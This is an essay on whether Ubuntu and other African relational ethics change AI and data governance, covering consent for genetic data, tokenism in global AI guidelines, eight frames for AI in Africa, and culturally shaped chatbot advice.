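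This can change the verdict. Imagine a firm that obeys every local law and gets the nearest village's signed agreement before it opens a dump. Someone who looked only for consent and compliance would have no objection. J. Mensah and van Wynsberghe could still object that the firm was using the villagers' poverty to give them a burden that its own neighbours would refuse, and that the villagers' grandchildren would have to live with it. But other theories can support the same objection. A utilitarian would count the harm to the grandchildren, and anyone opposed to exploitation could condemn the use of the villagers' poverty. The claims about ancestors and deities are more distinctive, but a government that relied on them would have to persuade citizens who do not share the belief.

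Nyamnjoh criticizes this second paper for lacking procedural detail, since it doesn't explain how its values would reshape governance structures or policy tools. The same criticism applies to his own idea of relational integrity, because he names collective processes but doesn't describe any.

### Reaching the same conclusions without Ubuntu

Nyamnjoh attributes his conclusions about data to relational frameworks "like but not limited to Ubuntu", and African feminists have developed others. Olojede, in *Of African feminist philosophy and technological capitalism*, sets an African feminist ethics of care against a technology industry that thrives on data colonialism. AI4D Africa (2023) discusses neocolonialism, privacy and data justice from the standpoint of Afro-feminism. The Ugandan scholar Sylvia Tamale, who has advanced Afro-feminism, wants theories that start from the varied lives of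 African women and challenge every form of domination over them. In a webinar described in EthicsLab's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), Ololade Faniyi and Irene Mwendwa presented African feminist thought as a source of criticism and political alternatives for data governance.

Not all of these writers would welcome a merger with the feminist ethics of care developed in Europe and North America. Omotoso (2025) criticises Gouws and van Zyl for combining Northern care ethics with Ubuntu, and asks why they turn to care "as though it were all there is" in feminist ethics. Omotoso and Adomako Ampofo (2025) cite Imafidon's warning that Western feminists who rely on their own assumptions will misjudge how African women understand care. In *Of Place and Space*, Akoleowo (2025) writes that African feminist ethics shares some concerns with the Western ethics of care but gives different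 weight to race, place and economic conditions. A care ethicist might ask whether the hospital listened to Amina, and an African feminist might also ask why a public hospital needed the foreign company's money.

That second question matters, but it comes more from the history of colonialism and poverty than from Ubuntu's idea that a person is a person through other persons. The argument about data therefore shows that relational thinking can change an analysis, but it leaves unclear what Ubuntu itself contributes. Nyamnjoh can accept this, since he never requires Ubuntu to contribute something that feminist thinkers could not.

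### Protection from one's own community

Amina may have more to fear from her relatives than from the company. If the company collects DNA from her son as well, the results could show that her husband is not the boy's father. Individual consent lets her keep herself and her son out of the study without explaining why. She would lose that protection if her husband's family could consent for the whole household. A group can also silence members who oppose a study on principle, since the company will find it easier to deal with a leader who says everyone agrees.

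Feminist literature gives reason to take this danger seriously. Akoleowo writes that colonialism disrupted indigenous African moral philosophies, but that these philosophies also marginalised women. In *Battling on multiple frontiers*, Linda Mensah (2024) examines how people invoke culture to exclude women from artisanal and small-scale mining. A data commons is also a resource, and men could cite custom to keep women off the board that governs it.

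Nyamnjoh recognises the problem. He values Modestha Mensah and van Wynsberghe's paper partly because it examines how patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women, and he takes it to suggest that Ubuntu "must evolve". A defender could add that Ubuntu already contains a reason to change. If Amina's in-laws decide for her without hearing her, they fail to recognise her as a person, so their decision is bad by relational standards as well. This is a good reply, but being heard is worth little to Amina if she cannot refuse, so the reply brings back much of what the consent model was meant to protect.

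Odero and colleagues similarly concede that individual choices can sometimes be "more valuable than community ones". One way to act on this would be to require Amina's consent before anyone used her DNA, and also a board's approval for any use that put her relatives or community at risk. Neither could decide on the other's behalf. The board might still block a study that Amina wanted to join, which would be hard on her if the research offered her best hope of treatment. It should therefore have to identify a serious risk to other people, not merely disapprove of her choice.

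Such a rule would meet some of the demand for procedure, but somebody would still have to decide who sits on the board. Yilma argues that the normative structure of Ubuntu does not provide a "clear, coherent and practicable framework" for African AI ethics, and a way to choose the board's members is a good example of what is missing. Amina's relatives, her neighbours, other kidney patients and the speakers of her language are all communities with an interest in her DNA, and they may disagree. If the rules do not specify which of them must approve a study, the company can choose whichever is most likely to agree.

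## When including African ethics changes AI governance

Hospitals and companies usually base their AI rules on international guidelines, so the people who write those guidelines affect patients like Amina long before anyone chooses a local board. Pluralising AI ethics means drawing on more moral traditions when writing these guidelines, for concepts and not only for local examples. Nyamnjoh supports this, but he thinks it can leave AI governance unchanged.

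### The case for pluralising AI ethics

In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) made an earlier version of the case. They cite a survey by Jobin and colleagues, who found AI guidelines converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the guidelines differed over what these principles meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice. Most came from rich, mainly Western countries, and African countries took part only through international organisations.

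This matters because somebody has to interpret the principles. Almost everyone agrees that AI should respect autonomy, for example. Gwagwa and colleagues observe that Western bioethicists often take this to mean respecting decisions individuals make without undue pressure. By that standard, a woman whose uncles talk her out of borrowing from a lending app may look less free than one who accepts a loan alone. Gwagwa and colleagues also quote an account based on African ideas of personhood, on which a community can help someone to choose freely. On that account, the uncles may have made her more autonomous, as long as the decision remained hers. If a guideline only requires designers to respect autonomy, they have to choose between the two accounts, and most will probably choose the one they grew up with.

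The case also concerns who gets to supply the ideas. Yilma explains this with the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice, which occurs when people give a speaker less credibility because of who the speaker is. For example, a conference might invite a Kenyan scholar to describe a biased loan system and a German scholar to explain what fairness is. The organisers would be treating Kenya as a source of ethical problems and Germany as a source of ideas about them. A single conference would prove little, since the organisers may have invited the best-known expert on fairness, but Yilma reports that none of the recent comprehensive surveys of AI ethics guidelines found any from African organisations.

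The peacebuilding forum Kujenga Amani (2024) draws on the theorist Walter Mignolo to defend a "pluriversal" ethics, in which many equally valid worldviews coexist and none is a deviation from a Western norm. This is difficult to apply when worldviews conflict. If one tradition lets a husband's family consent for his wife and another forbids it, a hospital cannot follow both. The case for pluralising AI ethics doesn't depend on all worldviews being equally valid. It only requires people to judge African ideas on their merits, which includes rejecting some of them.

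Gwagwa and colleagues propose using Ubuntu to put existing principles into practice. Solidarity, for instance, would involve generosity, hospitality, compassion and friendliness. They admit that relational ethics isn't unique to Africa and that Ubuntu resembles the golden rule, but expect its use to have "practical and symbolic benefit". They also want guidelines to specify how to include people whose resources powered earlier industrial revolutions and now power AI, but who haven't become rich as a result. This demand is more radical, because a company could become friendlier without paying anyone more for Congolese cobalt.

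### Tokenism and political resistance

Nyamnjoh's Stellenbosch seminar was about the difference between these two kinds of demand. He granted that invoking Ubuntu may give African thought some legitimacy as a source of knowledge, but he wanted to go beyond "merely inserting Ubuntu into AI ethics", towards the political resistance in his subtitle. Suppose a company adds a sentence about Ubuntu to its AI principles and appoints a South African philosopher to its advisory board. This is cultural representation, but it becomes tokenism if the philosopher can't affect any product. African ethics becomes a means of resisting power if she can, for example, stop the company from selling surveillance software to a government that jails protesters.

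UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics shows how little inclusion can change. According to Yilma, six of the 24 experts who drafted it came from Africa. One member of the group, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, says they added a passage on human interconnectedness to incorporate Ubuntu, as well as Buddhism and Taoism. Yilma complains that the passage never explains how the idea applies to AI. Three such different traditions are also unlikely to have the same implications for technology, so a passage that suits all of them probably leaves out what is distinctive about each.

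Using Ubuntu to represent all African thought makes tokenism easier. A committee that has mentioned Ubuntu may feel it has dealt with Africa and never ask what African feminists or Ethiopian philosophers would add.

### Nyamnjoh's questions as a test

Nyamnjoh ends his Afrika Techno Policy essay by telling scholars to ask what Ubuntu "is allowed to do", and follows this with several questions. They can serve as a test of any proposal that invokes it:

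1. **Stakes:** Does Ubuntu reveal a harm or benefit that people had missed?
2. **Reasoning:** Does it give them a different way of deciding?
3. **Obligations and governance:** Does anyone owe something new, or gain a new power?
4. **Authority:** Does it challenge the right of the dominant frameworks to settle what counts as good ethics?

A ministry might want to use software to mark school essays. Someone could argue from Ubuntu that pupils would lose a relationship with a teacher who reads their work, which would change what is at stake. Teachers and parents might then discuss the plan until they reach a consensus, instead of the ministry comparing costs and error rates. Governance would change if teachers and parents could suspend the software. The authority of the dominant framework would change only if the ministry let their idea of a good education count against the seller's idea of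 accurate marking. If the ministry only added a proverb to the user manual, the answer to all four questions would be no.

Nyamnjoh doesn't specify how many questions a proposal has to pass. He gives some credit to proposals that change only the stakes, as when he praises J. Mensah and van Wynsberghe.

The test detects a difference, which may or may not be an improvement. Letting a husband's family consent for his wife would change governance a great deal, and for the worse. The test also undervalues an argument that reaches a familiar conclusion for new reasons. If villagers distrust talk of individual rights but accept a privacy law as a duty to their neighbours, Ubuntu has helped protect them even though the law is the same. This is one way Gwagwa and colleagues could be right about Ubuntu's practical benefit.

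### Eight pictures of AI in Africa

By July 2026, Nyamnjoh was looking beyond academic ethics. In their Africa Is a Country essay, he and Timcke describe eight frames, or ways of picturing AI and Africa, that influence what governments and companies do. Nyamnjoh and Timcke don't try to choose which frame is true. Each frame draws attention to some things and away from others.

| Frame | How it pictures AI in Africa | What its users may overlook |
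|---|---|---|
| African renaissance 2.0 | A way to skip traditional industrialisation and prosper | Debt, dependence and unequal ownership |
| Vulnerability | A source of surveillance, bias and exclusion | Africans' own power to shape technology |
| Anti-colonial | A system that extracts data, minerals and labour | Differences within Africa and room to negotiate |
| Sovereignty | A technology that African states should control | Reliance on foreign suppliers, and states that fail their citizens |
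| Ubuntu | A technology to judge by ideas of community and dignity | Who holds economic and technical power |
| Linguistic justice | A technology that neglects African languages | Who owns the systems that use those languages |
| Market pragmatist | A market that needs common rules to attract investors | Labour, ownership and democratic accountability |
| Frugal innovator | Cheap tools that people build with what they have | The need for public investment |

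In the Ubuntu frame, Africa is a "moral resource" that supplies the rest of the world with ideas about dignity, community and interdependence. The frame can challenge the assumption that AI users are separate individuals with rights and preferences. But Nyamnjoh and Timcke warn that, at its worst, it is "symbolically reparative and romantic rather than politically disruptive". People praise African philosophy to make up for past contempt towards it, while the same organisations keep control of infrastructure, capital and standards.

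Suppose Kenya's health ministry adopts an Ubuntu charter for a system that diagnoses tuberculosis. A foreign company may still own the data centre and be able to raise its prices. Investors abroad may still decide which disease the developers work on next. Foreign experts may still write the standard for how accurate a diagnosis must be.

Control over standards is the least visible of the three. Timcke (2024), in *Towards Tech Self-Determination*, notes that Africa imports almost all its digital technology, and calls the technical codes and specifications that come with it "a kind of shadow regulation". Formal law can have a similar effect. Chatham House expects that some African states may comply with the European Union's AI Act to sell to Europe, although nobody is likely to force them. A Nairobi firm that wants German customers will have to follow European rules, however Kenya words its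 own ethical principles.

Nyamnjoh and Timcke argue, however, that frames help to shape Africa, because people build institutions to serve whatever a frame draws attention to. They also think frames can support one another. The Ubuntu frame might therefore have more effect when combined with the sovereignty frame. A government could cite Ubuntu to explain why clinics should share control of their data, then use its legal powers to make that happen.

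### Ubuntu and a chatbot's life advice

Nyamnjoh's questions can be applied to an example he does not discuss himself, from a 2026 essay in the magazine Aeon by Fainos Mangena, a philosopher at the University of Zimbabwe. The example, which De Mauro (2026) quotes in *Colonialismo*, is of someone in Harare who asks an AI for advice about life. Mangena argues that the answer will partly reflect the values of the system's Western makers, and that over time the person may start acting on values they do not share.

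Suppose Tendai, a nurse in Harare, has a job offer in London, and her mother is ill. A chatbot advises her to put her career first and not to feel guilty. A version based on Ubuntu asks who would care for her mother, what her brothers could do, and whether the family has talked about it.

The stakes change because the first chatbot treats the mother's illness as an obstacle to Tendai's plans, while the second treats their relationship as part of what makes Tendai's life go well. The reasoning may also change if Tendai decides with her family rather than alone. Developers can already produce replies like the second chatbot's. In *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), a chatbot that used cognitive behavioural therapy techniques consistently encouraged social connection, spiritual practice and community life. That result covers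 only what the chatbot wrote, and more fitting advice may not make anyone feel better.

Ubuntu replies could also rely on stereotypes. *Insidious by Design* (2026) found that language models wrote stories in which African characters were defined by sacrifice for their families and communal obligation, while white characters had projects of their own. The paper argues that the models viewed African life through a Western lens and found it "either deficient or charming in its communalism". A chatbot that sends every Zimbabwean back to the family would make the same mistake. If Tendai's brothers take her wages and hit her, she needs help to leave. A good Ubuntu adviser would ask how her relatives treat her before telling her to consult them.

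It is also somewhat odd for a chatbot to recommend human company, given Naidoo's worry that chatbots get people used to a substitute for it. Tendai might once have taken her problem to an aunt, but now she asks the chatbot first, even if it tells her to phone her aunt.

Governance has not changed. The company still stores Tendai's conversation, decides what Ubuntu means and can withdraw the Ubuntu version at any time. Zimbabweans have no more power over the company than before. The proposal also does little to challenge the dominant framework's authority, because the company has added Ubuntu to its product as one more setting.

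Changing who owns and governs the system is a separate task. *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (allAfrica, October 2026) reported that the start-up Vambo AI had released MORENA, a language model trained from scratch for 12 African languages, along with English and French. MORENA is open-weight, which means that others can download it and run it themselves. A Zimbabwean university could adapt it, and no foreign company could switch it off. But MORENA has only 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading models, so local control might mean worse advice. African ownership would also not guarantee Ubuntu values, since a start-up in Cape Town could sell the same individualist advice as one in California.

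The difference between inclusion and control is especially clear in language support. According to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026), a comparison of 20 language models found support for 41 African languages, leaving more than 98% of African languages unsupported. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy worked in every model. Adding a language would benefit its speakers by giving them access they now lack, even if ownership stayed the same. But Nyamnjoh and Timcke warn in Africa Is a Country that an AI that speaks African languages can still be part of an extractive system. It might collect more data because more people can talk to it.

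Community control could go further than a national start-up. In *Weaving the digital web*, Ryakitimbo links Ubuntu with community networks, internet services that residents run for themselves. If the people who used an advice service also elected its managers, they could change the answers and remove managers who misused their conversations. That would give a good answer to Nyamnjoh's question about governance, although the service would still need money and technical skill.

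### Yilma's case against relying on Ubuntu

Yilma doubts that Ubuntu is ready for any of this work, for three reasons. First, its principles are unclear. Scholars list solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, but these are also broad ideas, and Yilma sees little evidence that solidarity or consensus is distinctively African. Second, nobody has shown how a developer should turn "a person is a person through others" into a design. Third, Ubuntu does not represent the whole continent. Yilma argues that it isn't firmly established even in southern Africa, noting that South Africa's 1993 interim constitution mentioned it but the current one does not.

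Yilma then looks for Ubuntu in the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's comes close. It lists concepts including people, the planet, peace and solidarity, but doesn't name Ubuntu. The African Union's 2024 strategy does name it, and calls for ethical guidelines that "respect" such values. He thinks this wording treats AI as a threat to African values instead of using them to define AI ethics. He concludes that African institutions should first define African AI ethics and specify how it applies.

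The survey is stronger evidence against the claim that governments use Ubuntu than against Ubuntu itself. Yilma chose the five countries because they had published strategies in English, and government ministries or senior officials led most of the drafting. Mauritius took its benchmarks mainly from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Egypt set out to interpret international guidelines. If officials copy foreign models, Ubuntu may be absent from the strategies because of the foreign dominance its supporters complain about.

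The demand for distinctively African principles also seems too strict. People don't reject fairness as a Western principle just because it is valued elsewhere too. Vague ideas can still guide decisions. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges appealed to ubuntu. But they could also rely on the rights to life and dignity, so Nyamnjoh could still ask whether ubuntu changed the outcome.

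Nyamnjoh already accepts much of Yilma's first two criticisms, which resemble his own complaint about the literature. But Yilma's next step would be to write definitions that can guide action, while Nyamnjoh wants to use Ubuntu to shift power. The two proposals depend on each other to some extent, because a precise definition might go unused in a policy document, and people campaigning to shift power need to specify who should receive it.

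### Broad labels and the need for politics

Yilma's third criticism leads to a wider objection, that "African" and "Western" are too broad to be useful. Metz's definition of African ethics, for example, leaves out the Arab peoples of North Africa, yet Egypt chaired the African Union's working group on AI. Nyamnjoh accepts much of this. He objects to reducing African thought to Ubuntu, and he and Timcke deny that there is a single African path for AI. Yet he calls for an "African-centered relational ethics" and contrasts Ubuntu with "Western liberal frameworks". He can defend the labels as political, since Egypt and Zimbabwe can bargain together for cheaper computing power even if they disagree about ancestors. This defense justifies a common negotiating position, but not the claim that they share a moral philosophy.

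A sceptic might add that redistribution depends far more on politics than on philosophy. Primus (2026), in *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework*, observes that new technologies tend to benefit those who already have capital, infrastructure and capable institutions. No interpretation of Ubuntu will increase the electricity supply or lower the price of cloud computing. Nyamnjoh's warning about the Ubuntu frame shows that he largely agrees. He and Timcke make the same point about sovereignty when they note that a state can declare authority over technology without materially controlling it.

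But politics alone does not settle who should gain. An African government could take over a foreign data centre and use it to track journalists. Power would move from a company to the state, and the journalists would be worse off. To object, someone has to say what the state owes the people whose data it now holds, and Ubuntu could help answer that.
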